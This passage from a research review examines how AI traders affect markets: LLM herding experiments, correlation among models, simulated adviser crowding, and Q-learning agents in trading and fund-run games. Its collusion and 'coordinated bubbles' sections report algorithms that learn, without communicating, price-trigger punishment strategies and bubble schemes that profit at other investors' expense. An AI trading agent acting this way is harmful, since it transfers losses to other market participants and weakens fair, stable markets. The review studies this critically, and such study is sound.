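Copies of a model might also herd, which would make them act even more alike than their shared training does. In a later version of their paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested this by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A market maker updates the price after each trade. A trader herds by ignoring the signal and doing what the majority has done.

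In one version, the market maker does not know whether there has been any news, so the price reacts slowly to trades. Following the crowd can then be profitable.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models | Language models with guidance on maximising profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The models herded less than people partly because they failed to use the information in earlier trades. In one session, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that if it received a bad signal, it should value the asset at 30 and sell. A trader who also took the earlier trades into account would have valued the asset at 83 and bought it even with a bad signal. When Hansen and Lee's prompts explained how to make the most profitable decision, herding became common and the average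 expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. Any firm that trades with such models therefore has a strong reason to give them the same guidance.

In the other version of the experiment, the price already reflects every earlier trade and herding is never profitable. The models did better than the professionals here too, and for a sounder reason. They followed their signals in 61% of decisions, against 46% for the professionals, and never herded, while the professionals herded about 5% of the time.

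Copies of an AI model can trade alike even if they never herd. The experiment gave each trader a separately drawn signal, whereas thousands of copies in a real market would read the same company report. If each copy trusts its own interpretation, they all act on the same interpretation. Separate signals are also somewhat correlated, because each tends to match the truth. A signal that is right 70% of the time has a correlation of 0.4 with the truth, so two such signals have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with each other. Orders based on separate signals push the price towards the truth, while the errors in them are independent and tend to cancel out.

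Swapping the colours that stood for good and bad news exposed a weakness that copies of a model would share. The models followed their signals 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 50.8% of the time when the colours were swapped. After the swap, they traded against both possible signals in a quarter of cases.

The four models (Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro) date from 2024 and early 2025, and their average combines very different results. Where herding was never profitable, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37%. These results are a weak guide to newer models because they vary so much between models of the same generation.

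### Markets made up of language models

In a 2025 paper, Lopez-Lira simulated a stock market in which every trader was a language model. Prompts assigned the models roles such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker, and the models kept to them. Hansen and Lee note that Lopez-Lira proposes using the simulated market for counterfactual experiments, in which a researcher changes one condition and runs the market again. Because the models kept to their roles so reliably, firms that gave their models similar instructions would get similar trading, whichever models they used.

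*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as the traders in a classic experiment. Human traders regularly create bubbles in this experiment, even though they can all work out what the asset is worth. The models' strategies varied less than people's, and large bubbles did not reliably appear. In this case, similar trading went with a stable market because most of the models priced the asset sensibly.

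Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran the same kind of market with fourteen models and got a less reassuring result. Each market contained 20 copies of one model, trading a share over 20 periods. The share paid 0.7 a period on average and cash earned 5%, so the share was always worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, which the prompt stated.

When every trader was a copy of DeepSeek V3, the market priced the share almost perfectly. The root-mean-square pricing error was about 11 with copies of Llama 3.1 70B and about 10 with copies of GPT-4o mini. With copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a slightly newer version of Llama 3.1 70B, it was only 0.2. The older Llama version produced a severe bubble and the newer one did not, so a routine update could change how a market of copies behaves.

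Even so, all the models forecast that recent price changes would continue. An extra 1% rise in one period added between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points to their forecast return over the next ten periods. They also traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Together these tendencies can feed a bubble, because a price rise leads to higher forecasts, which lead to purchases that raise the price again.

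Ouyang and Sui then added an instruction to every trader's prompt that either encouraged or discouraged one habit. The figure they report without an added instruction is 17.0.

| Habit | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing in a "new era" | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Chasing price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating from past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
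| Herding | 17.1 | 16.5 |

The paper describes these figures as scores for the strength of each habit, but its scoring scale runs from 0 to 1, so they are almost certainly average prices. If so, some prompts more than doubled the overpricing and others removed most of it. The instruction to herd made almost no difference. Encouraging traders to fear losses brought the average price down to 14.1.

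The calming prompts worked by directing traders back to a known value of 14, but real shares have no known value. Giving every trader the same prompt is also a form of monoculture, because they would all anchor on any bad estimate of value it contained. Most of the fourteen models are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their successors may behave differently, as the two Llama versions did.

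More recent models can fail differently. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a market for a generic good with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The best outcome was six trades a round at about $2.00, which human traders approached within five rounds. Copies of GPT-5.4 averaged two to four trades a round. They kept improving their own offers by a cent instead of accepting another trader's, and missed many profitable trades. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human result, though its prices in the final round were about three times as dispersed as the human traders' prices.

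That market did not crash. But a crash ends when someone is willing to buy immediately, and such a buyer would be hard to find if the traders were all copies of the same model, waiting for a slightly better price.

### Why agreement can help or mislead

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, offer the fullest account of when similar models help a market and when they harm it. They divide each trader's order into two parts. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, one part responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price towards value. The remainder responds to everything else, such as the recent trend, the trader's spare cash or a story in the news. If the remainder has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between traders, its average over N traders has variance

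ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

As N grows, the right-hand term shrinks towards zero, leaving ρσ². The whole expression equals σ²/N_eff, so it is the formula for N_eff rearranged.

To measure ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied in price gap, trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of the response that the price gap explained, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. The floor, ρσ², was 0.010 and a single model's variance was 0.021, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.48 between different models.

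Pairs of models with more general ability were more alike. Ability and having the same provider together accounted for 48% of the variation in how alike pairs were when ability was measured one way, and 58% when it was measured another way. Having the same provider made no significant difference by itself. Two models with high ability from different providers were more alike than two with low ability from the same provider.

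These estimates need some caution. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations and the statistical tests look stronger than they are. Each response was also an average of five attempts, which removes random variation and makes the models look more alike than their individual orders would. The remainder includes sensible reactions to a trend or to an analyst's argument, so it is not all error.

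Ross and colleagues then put language models into a market with one share. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The other participants were a market maker and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as copies of the model replaced the noise traders. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking matched how strongly each model traded on a given gap. Ross and colleagues still call the outcome mixed, because the models made the market less stable at its worst moments.

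In another experiment, every trader received eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high. If the true value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100, a trader who believes the comments puts the value between 92 and 96, so it sells when it should buy. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. The proportion of orders that pushed the price towards value fell from 100% under neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

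The models were equally similar in both experiments. In the first, each model received a noisy but genuine estimate of value, so acting alike corrected the price faster. In the second, they all received the same false reason to distrust that estimate, and acting alike pushed the price away from value.

Real markets lie between these conditions, because nobody tells investors the true value of a share, even approximately, and false reports rarely stay unanimous for long. The comments also told the traders to act on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. Beating random traders is a low standard, so the first result does not establish that language models would price shares better than the professional investors they might replace. The market experiments used only three to five runs per condition. They included none of the strongest models as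 of late 2026, for which the paper's claim about capability matters most.

### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

When traders can trade only one share, agreement among them has to move the whole market. In Kohli's model, AI advisers manage clients' portfolios of 20 different shares, so agreement can also move money from one share to another.

Kohli borrows the estimate by Ross and colleagues that 48% of the variation in models' views is common to all providers, and assumes that 40% of each client's view is personal. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. At that concentration, the advisers are equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients they serve. Splitting the clients equally among a great many providers would raise that number only to 3.5. The result depends more on the personal share, which is a guess. If that share were 80%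 instead of 40%, the 2.0 would rise to about 6.

Having only two independent opinions in the market did not make crashes worse in Kohli's simulation. When an adviser predicts that chipmakers will do better than banks, it sells bank shares and buys chipmakers. If a million clients get the same advice, they crowd into particular shares. Bank shares fall and chipmakers rise, but the index hardly moves. The index falls when clients cut their total holdings of shares, which in the model they do mainly because of volatility targets, loss limits and a burst of activity after large market moves. These respond to the same price data whichever company built the adviser.

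Making the advisers act more boldly on their opinions increased extreme five-day moves in single shares from 3.9% to 4.9%, but extreme market-wide falls stayed at just under 2%.

The link between provider concentration and crowding is weaker than Kohli's summary implies. When the advisers acted boldly, splitting clients among ten equal providers reduced the movement of shares relative to one another by 5% (±3). When they did not, the reduction was 1% (±3), which may be no effect. More personal advice reduced this movement by 15% and 10% respectively. Moving clients between providers probably leaves much of the agreement in place because about half of the models' output is common to all of them.

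Bad advice from one provider moved the market more when that provider served more of the clients. Kohli made a single provider's advice falsely pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% when it served 40% and 0.19% when it served 10%. When Kohli made every provider's advice falsely pessimistic in the same way, the market fell by about 1.2% however the clients were divided.

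The tests of possible remedies show the same split between opinions and rules.

| Change | Effect on extreme market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| Personal share of views raised to 80% | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise added to every view | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on the advisers' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
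| The last three combined | −63% (±4) |

Adding noise backfired because it caused a lot of pointless trading, which cost clients about 2.3% a year. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, and its benefit stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli varied the assumptions in 14 ways.

Kohli also replayed past crises with the advisers holding 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedy, they deepened it by 2.5 points, though with a margin of error of 2.6. They did not deepen the 2008 low, because they sold early in that slow decline and bought again before it ended.

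These advisers are programs that follow fixed rules and use no language model. The similarity of models is therefore an input to the simulation, which provides no new evidence for it. The simulation also leaves out arbitrageurs, who might buy what the advisers sell or sell ahead of them.

### Would a greater variety of models help?

Responding to worries about monoculture, the economist Tyler Cowen has said that more variety among models may reduce the risk of a crash. How much it helps depends on how different the models are. Suppose a very large number of traders divide equally among M models. Traders using the same model have a correlation of 0.68, the figure Begin and colleagues found across four model families, and traders using different models have a correlation of c. The average correlation is then 0.68/M + c(1 − 1/M), and the effective number of traders is 1 divided by this average.

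| Number of models | Effective traders if c = 0.40 | Effective traders if c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 10 |

At the measured c of 0.40, replacing one model with four reduces the standard deviation of total orders by only 17%. If c were 0.10, the reduction would be 40%. Cowen's reply is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the measured correlations between language models make a large effect unlikely.

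Ross and colleagues' finding that the provider made no difference and the benefit of mixing models that Begin and colleagues report can both hold. Ross and colleagues compared pairs of different models, some from the same company, while Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with different models. Using different models instead of identical copies may help, even if it hardly matters which company made each model.

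Using a variety of models protects best against a fault that only one model has, as in Kohli's test with a single misled provider. When Ouyang and Sui ran auctions with two models at once, adding a sensible model often reduced the mispricing caused by a bubble-prone one, but in some pairings the bubble-prone model still pulled the price up. Variety may do very little against a convincing falsehood. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave the same fake headline to three mid-2026 models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and all three sold their entire position.

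The reply is stronger if variety means more than a choice of language model. Different roles made copies of one model less alike, and different risk settings halved the extreme falls in Kohli's simulation, while a wider choice of providers did not reduce them. Other kinds of AI may add further variety, since Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found systematic differences between language models and Q-learning programs in *Ex Machina*. The first AI traders in a market of people may also make it more varied if their errors differ from human ones, but that benefit would shrink as they replaced the people.

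Competition could make traders more alike or less alike. Each firm wants the most capable model, and the most capable models seem to be the most alike. But a trade is less profitable when many firms make it, as in the example where ten firms all lost money buying a share that one firm alone could have bought at a profit. This gives firms a reason to differ, provided they can tell that a trade is crowded before they make it.

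## What do trial-and-error learning algorithms do to a market they share?

A reinforcement learner changes its behaviour when a trade stops making money, so in principle a firm could rely on it to move away from crowded trades. But when several learners share a market, each one's profits depend on the others, which are changing too. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that testing each program alone is therefore not enough. Public data do not show which traders use which algorithms, so researchers have mostly studied how learners affect one another in simulated markets.

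### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can distinguish (a state, s) and a column for each action it can take (a). The entry Q(s, a) estimates what that action is worth in that situation, counting later profits as well as the immediate one. After each action, the program updates a single entry:

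new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for s′. The discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later profits, and the learning rate α sets the weight given to the latest experience. Suppose the old entry is 10, the profit is 4, the highest entry in the row for s′ is 8, ρ is 0.95 and α is 0.1. The term in brackets is 4 + 0.95 × 8 = 11.6, and the new entry is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11.6 = 10.16.

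The learning rate also determines the length of the program's memory. With α at 0.1, an experience loses half its weight after about seven more updates to the same entry. With α at 0.01, that takes about 69 updates. A high rate lets the program adapt quickly, but a few unlucky results can dominate an estimate.

The program explores by picking a random action with probability ε, and otherwise picks the action with the highest entry. Without exploration, it might never discover that it had underestimated an action. Developers usually start with a high ε and shrink it towards zero, because random trades cost money. Once exploration has ended, the program learns only about the actions it already prefers. It keeps using an action it has overestimated and soon corrects the estimate, but it avoids an action it has underestimated, so that mistake can last indefinitely.

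### Tacit collusion

Traders collude tacitly when, without agreeing or communicating, they earn more than competition would allow. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning programs do this in a simulated market.

In each period, two speculators learn the exact value of an asset that expires at the end of the period, such as an option on its last day. Each sends an order without seeing the other's. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys more when its price is below the long-run average value. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent them, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding the asset against the cost of mispricing it.

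Suppose the asset is worth $100 on average but $112 today, and each unit that the speculators buy raises the price by $1.

| Each speculator buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (competition) | $108 | $16.00 |
| 3.5 | $107 | $17.50 |
| 3 (a cartel) | $106 | $18.00 |

The two speculators earn the most together if both hold back, but each has a reason to cheat. If one buys 3 units and the other cheats by buying 4.5, the price is $107.50. The cheat earns $20.25 and the other speculator earns only $13.50.

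Dou and colleagues score profits on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. With little random trading, two Q-learning speculators scored about 0.75 on average (the middle row of the table). Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, despite the high score, because even a perfect cartel would add only 12.5% in this example.

The programs had learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously when the last price was close to what cautious trading would produce, and aggressively when it had moved too far from that level. The researchers checked this by making one trained program trade too much for a single period. That program earned more than usual and its rival earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

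Another test added an unexpected random order, which moved the price without either speculator cheating. An order 0.25% as large as a speculator's typical order had no effect on the programs' next actions. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off responses of about the same strength, as if each had tripped the same trigger. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the collusion score fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs were, at least in effect, using prices to police one another.

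The update rule contains nothing about rivals or punishment, so it is not obvious how the programs arrive at such a strategy. Dou and colleagues explain it in stages. While all the programs are still trading at random, large orders do best on average. In the example, if a rival's orders average 3.5 units, the best reply is 4.25. When exploration fades, all the programs therefore place large orders, which move the price too far and lead to poor profits. These poor profits lower the entries in the row for "the last price moved too far".

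The last term of the update rule then spreads this information. A large order placed after a moderate price leads to the row with low entries, so its estimate eventually falls below that of a small order. Once all the programs have switched to small orders, those orders pay well and the programs keep placing them. After the price has moved too far, large orders still have the highest estimate, which produces the punishment.

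With heavy random trading, the last price reveals little about what the rival did, and the programs did not respond when one of them traded too much. Yet their profits were again well above the competitive level, this time because Q-learning corrects some mistakes more readily than others. Random orders from other traders affect the profit on a large order more than on a small one. After a very bad loss, a program stops placing large orders, so it never gets the further results that would show the loss was bad luck. After a very good result, it repeats the order until good and bad luck average out. The programs therefore abandon large orders more often than the orders' average profit justifies, and the small orders that remain happen to resemble those of a cartel.

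Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Profits were lowest at intermediate levels of noise, where neither route works well.

### What collusion does to prices and depth

By either route, collusion made the market less liquid and prices less informative. In the example, with a score of 0.75 instead of 0, the price stops at $107 instead of $108, leaving it $5 below the true value instead of $4. The study measures informativeness by how much the speculators' orders vary relative to the random ones, and orders seven-eighths as large lower this measure by about 23%. Increasing the number of speculators from two to nine made prices more informative and the market more liquid, relative to what a perfect cartel would produce.

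Most of the speculators' profits came from the investors who ignore news. In the low-noise experiment, each speculator earned about 54 on average, and these investors together lost about 108. In the high-noise experiment, these investors lost about 88 and the noise traders lost about 20.

Colluding speculators weaken one of the forces that can stop a crash, though they do not crash a market by themselves. They know what an asset is worth but place smaller orders when the price is wrong. However, the model gives them the true value, so it leaves out any information that a real learning program might find. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) points to evidence that machine learning can make share prices more informative by extracting signals about future returns, and this might add more information than collusion removes.

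Collusion among market makers would affect depth more directly. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo used Q-learning programs as market makers in a study accepted by the *Review of Financial Studies*. Anand and colleagues cite it as another case in which learning programs settled on an outcome profitable for all of them. Other traders would pay for such an outcome through a wider gap between bid and ask prices. The speculators in the other experiment faced a market maker that was not trying to profit from them, so a market in which both speculators and market makers learn to compete less could be worse than either study suggests.

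### Runs on a sound fund

In a run, investors withdraw because they expect others to, and their withdrawals cause the damage they feared. Anand and colleagues built a game in which 30 of a mutual fund's 50 investors choose whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1 and staying pays up to 2θ, where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments and ranges from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so each redemption leaves less for those who stay.

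At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors do, so the better choice depends on what the others do. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77.

A second version adds default risk. The fund's investments now return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave the same way. In two further versions, without default risk, each investor sees only a private signal, which is θ plus a random error of up to 0.01 in one version and up to 0.05 in the other.

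| Version of the game | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| No default risk | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Divided between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| Default risk | All redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Precise private signals | Close to theory | Close to theory |
| Noisy private signals | Too many redeem | Close to theory |

Default risk made the Q-learning investors abandon funds that were strong enough to survive even if everyone else left. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

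For example, suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 with probability 0.9 and nothing if there is a default. The program has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.8 on average. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single default cuts that estimate to 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the program redeems. If it has stopped exploring, it will redeem every time from then on, even though staying once more would probably pay 2 and raise the estimate to 1.45, enough to reverse the decision.

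The experiment used a learning rate of 0.1, which makes the trap much slower. An estimate of 1.8 falls below 1 only after six defaults in a row, or a somewhat longer run with only a few successes. This helps to explain why the investors still stayed when θ was 0.9. But they faced the decision in 500,000 rounds of training, enough for unlikely runs of defaults to occur. Each investor who leaves also lowers the payoff for those who remain, so their estimates fall below 1 more easily.

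The run therefore depends partly on how long the investors have been learning. At θ = 0.8, they first learned to stay, as they should, and later drifted back towards redeeming. Lower learning rates delayed the reversal, and the slowest learners were still staying at the end of the experiment. Reducing the losses helped more. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which investors switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 0.2, and they no longer left when staying was clearly better. When the fund could instead run out of cash, so that the last investors to redeem might get nothing, the switching point rose to about 0.95. Redeeming was now risky for investors at the back of the queue, but those who stayed were certain to lose everything in a mass withdrawal.

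This bias also produced collusion in the noisy trading market, where it removed large orders and raised everyone's profits. Here it leaves everyone worse off because the learners stop choosing to stay. Whether the bias benefits the learners depends on whether the volatile action it drives out hurts or helps the others.

### Why private signals helped only the language models

The language-model investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, each given the same description of the game. They calculated averages instead of learning from losses, so default risk hardly affected them. They had difficulty predicting what the others would do. At θ = 0.6, a copy could correctly calculate that staying was worthwhile unless 20 others redeemed, but it couldn't tell from the description how many would. Some copies assumed that everyone would settle on the better outcome and stayed.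 Others assumed the worst, or an even chance of either choice, and redeemed.

Each copy can use its private signal to reason about the others. If its own signal is 0.60 and signals are within 0.05 of the truth, every other signal must lie between 0.50 and 0.70, and half of them are likely to be lower than its own. The natural rule is to redeem if the signal is below some cutoff and to expect the others to do the same. In this game, only a cutoff of about 0.57 is consistent with every copy reasoning this way. In the run that Anand and colleagues analysed, all 30 copies arrived at a cutoff rule. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but this time they split because their signals differed, not because they had different theories about one another.

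For a Q-learning investor, a signal only determines which row of its Q-table it reads. The investor has no beliefs about the others that the signal could correct. In the version without default risk, the Q-learners were already acting together, so they had no coordination problem to solve. Noisy signals made some of them redeem while others stayed, which lowered the payoff for staying and the learners' estimates of it.

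In the full study, Q-learners followed the theory closely when private signals were precise but redeemed too often when signals were noisy. Even with noisy signals, the outcome was a lasting partial withdrawal, which is less dangerous than a complete one. These results are more mixed than the research bulletin's description of Q-learners as unresponsive to private signals.

These results come from one model, with three runs for each version, so they do not show that language models in general are safer investors. When the prompt described the same choices abstractly, without mentioning a fund, fewer copies redeemed. The wording of a prompt could therefore shift many investors at once.

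Like a run, a speculative attack on a currency is a self-fulfilling crisis, because it succeeds only if enough traders sell at the same time. According to Anand and colleagues, Yang (2024) found that Q-learning can trigger such attacks in a game with two traders. Two traders is a very small group, but the result suggests that learning programs can cause a crisis by themselves in more than one kind of game.

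### Coordinated bubbles

The Q-learning speculators described so far react to their current situation. Newer programs can also plan, which means predicting how an action now will change the situations they face later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises Dou's joint work with Goldstein and Ji on what happens when speculators can plan.

The model assumes that some investors follow trends, buying after the price rises and selling after it falls. It also assumes that arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against a mispricing, have limited capital, and that there are so few informed speculators that each one's orders move the price.

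A simple example, much cruder than the model, shows why a bubble can then be profitable. A share is worth $100. Buying a share raises the price by $1, and selling one lowers it by $1. In each step, trend followers buy 0.8 shares for every $1 the price rose in the previous step, or sell 0.8 shares for every $1 it fell. Two speculators buy two shares each.

| Step | Speculators | Trend followers | Price |
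|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 4 | – | $104.00 |
| 2 | Wait | Buy 3.2 | $107.20 |
| 3 | Sell 4 | Buy 2.56 | $105.76 |
| 4 | – | Sell 1.15 | $104.61 |
| Later | – | Keep selling | Back to $100 |

The speculators buy at $104.00 and sell at $105.76, making a profit of $3.52 each. One of them acting alone would have made only $1.76, so each gains from the other's participation. The trend followers buy near the top and sell on the way down. The speculators profit only if the trend followers respond strongly enough to price changes. If the trend followers traded 0.5 shares for each $1 change, the speculators would have to sell at $103 and would lose money. In this example, the speculators break even when that figure is about 0.62 shares.

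Such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion for two reasons. Once the price is far above value, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others do. The threat of punishment is also weak, because a speculator who defects early prevents a large bubble from forming, which leaves the others with little means of punishment. Dou reports that speculators trained by reinforcement learning with a planning module overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate form of the price-trigger strategy. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles, exploited the trend followers and made the market considerably more fragile.

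In Goldstein's example, the bubble begins with real good news. The planning speculators push the price above the new value, then unwind their positions until it returns there. Speculators using ordinary Q-learning do not do this. A single price path cannot establish how large or common such bubbles would be, and Goldstein still described the study as work in progress in 2026.

Speculators can also use the strategy in reverse, selling first and buying back after others have sold. This version matters more for crashes, because many traders in real markets follow rules that make them sell after prices fall. In Zhao's account, the traders who bought ahead of South Korea's leveraged funds didn't need a learning algorithm or coordination. Planning programs would be a new danger mainly if they found such opportunities sooner, or found them in markets where a trader acting alone could not exploit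 them.

Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) find that even a single Q-learning trader makes prices more volatile in a market where all other investors are fully rational. The trader's demand depends on its past returns, which its own trades affect, and this creates a feedback loop. Yet when the other investors have strong reasons to share risk, the trader's presence can make investors better off on average, so higher volatility alone does not show that a learning program has done harm.

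### How far do the results apply to real markets?

Goldstein considers these experiments more credible than experiments with people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas an algorithm cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real exchange. This is true of an algorithm that is just a table of numbers, but we still learn little about real markets if firms use other algorithms or if the simulated market lacks something important.

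The algorithms are simpler than those used in real markets. In the collusion experiment, a program distinguished 31 prices, ten possible values for the last asset and ten for the current one, and chose among 15 order sizes, so its table had 46,500 entries. A commercial system might read the entire order book and use a neural network to estimate what each action is worth.

Making the programs more sophisticated could strengthen or weaken collusion. When Dou and colleagues let their programs see more of the past, collusion through price triggers became stronger, but more accurate learning weakened the collusion that came from bias. Tacit collusion also occurs among programs that don't store what they learn in small tables. Anand and colleagues cite Cont and Xiong, who found it with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and Fish and colleagues, who found it among language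 models setting prices.

Standard Q-learning also does not use information that a real firm would have. An investor who has left a fund can still look up what it paid those who stayed, and use that to correct an estimate that had fallen too low. Q-learning updates only its estimate for the action it took. Dou and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that calculating what other actions would have earned requires a model of the market, which may be wrong. That is a reasonable argument for trading, where a larger order would have changed the price. It is much less convincing for a small investor in a fund that publishes its returns, so the hot stove effect may be easier to avoid in practice than the experiment suggests.

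The colluding programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods before their strategies stopped changing. US exchanges are open for about 5.9 million seconds a year, so at one decision a second, the shortest run would take more than three years and the longest about 8,500. At one decision a millisecond, the runs would take from less than one trading day to about eight and a half years, but the market would have to stay much the same throughout.

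Firms can train their programs faster in a simulator, but the programs then learn against imitations of their rivals. A price-trigger strategy works because the programs have adapted to one another. In these experiments they adapted by training together, so it remains unclear whether programs trained separately at competing firms would collude when they first traded with each other on an exchange.

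Outcomes also depend on parameters the developer chooses. Across 16 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average collusion score ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 when noise was low, and from 0.1 to 0.9 when it was high. Dou and colleagues call the profits robust. Profits were above the competitive level in every combination, but the lowest scores were close to competition.

In the noisy market, choosing a learning rate is itself a competitive decision. The table gives a firm's collusion score for each combination of its own and its rival's learning rates, using the lowest rate tested (0.001, at which an algorithm learns slowly but accurately) and the highest (0.1).

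| | Rival uses 0.001 | Rival uses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Firm uses 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A firm earns more with the accurate learner whatever its rival does. If both firms therefore choose it, they end up at 0.2 and lose most of the collusive profit. Dou and colleagues reply that programs able to learn their own learning rate jointly settled on crude settings and kept the higher profits. But engineers at a trading firm normally choose the learning rate, and they have a strong incentive to improve on a rival's program. Collusion through bias therefore looks less likely to survive among well-funded firms than collusion through price triggers, which did not depend on inaccurate learning.

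With heavy noise, the reported collusion score rose as the number of speculators increased, although the study's own proposition implies that it should fall. The study nevertheless describes this result and the proposition as consistent. This may be only a mistake in the text, but it matters because a market with many learning programs would be much less worrying if having many of them were enough to restore competition.

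Independent support is stronger for the learning bias than for price triggers or bubbles. Anand and colleagues found the bias in a different game with different payoffs, and they compare it with the "artificial stupidity" of the trading experiment. The closest evidence from outside a simulation is a study of German filling stations by Assad and colleagues, which Dou and colleagues cite as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion. Filling stations post their prices publicly and sell much the same product every day, so a rival's move is far easier to see there than among the anonymous orders in a securities order book.

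## Is there evidence from real markets that AI trading is destabilising?

Studies of real markets have neither established nor ruled out that AI trading is destabilising. Researchers can run the same simulated market with and without AI traders, but they can't do this with a real stock exchange. Field studies instead compare funds that use AI with funds that don't, or examine what happens when investors suddenly lose access to an AI tool.

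### Why the effect is hard to isolate

An exchange knows which firm sent an order and when, but not whether AI chose the trade. Ren and colleagues point out that the order audit trail can still show what a language-model agent ordered, but no longer why. Researchers therefore have to rely on what firms disclose. A fund that mentions machine learning in its prospectus may use it for every trade or only for a single research tool, and other funds may use it heavily without mentioning it.

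Firms that adopt AI are also probably more likely than other firms to have used statistical models already. The losses of August 2007 suggest that funds using such models could trade alike long before modern AI. If researchers simply compared adopters with non-adopters, they would attribute that older similarity to AI.

Common holdings and common news add to the problem. Axios' *AI is making hedge funds unable to hedge* (2025) reported a 12-month correlation of 0.955 between hedge funds and the S&P 500, near the top of its historical range. The headline attributes this to AI, but Jon Caplis of the data firm PivotalPath told Axios that the funds had much more exposure to ordinary shares than investors had thought. Two funds that both own the index will rise and fall together even if neither uses algorithms.

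Investors' use of AI may sometimes be a result of heavy trading rather than its cause. Ecker and colleagues studied investors' questions to a chatbot and found that frequent questions about a share often coincide with heavy trading and a widening gap between bid and ask prices. One of the researchers, Professor Wu, told CUHK Business School that chatbots reflect existing market sentiment rather than influencing trading independently, although users who trust the answers might still push the price up.

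### What US fund filings can detect

*AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of US funds. This November 2026 revision replaces an earlier version that estimated AI feedback makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. The evidence now comes from public filings, and the remaining theoretical model is illustrative and not calibrated to data.

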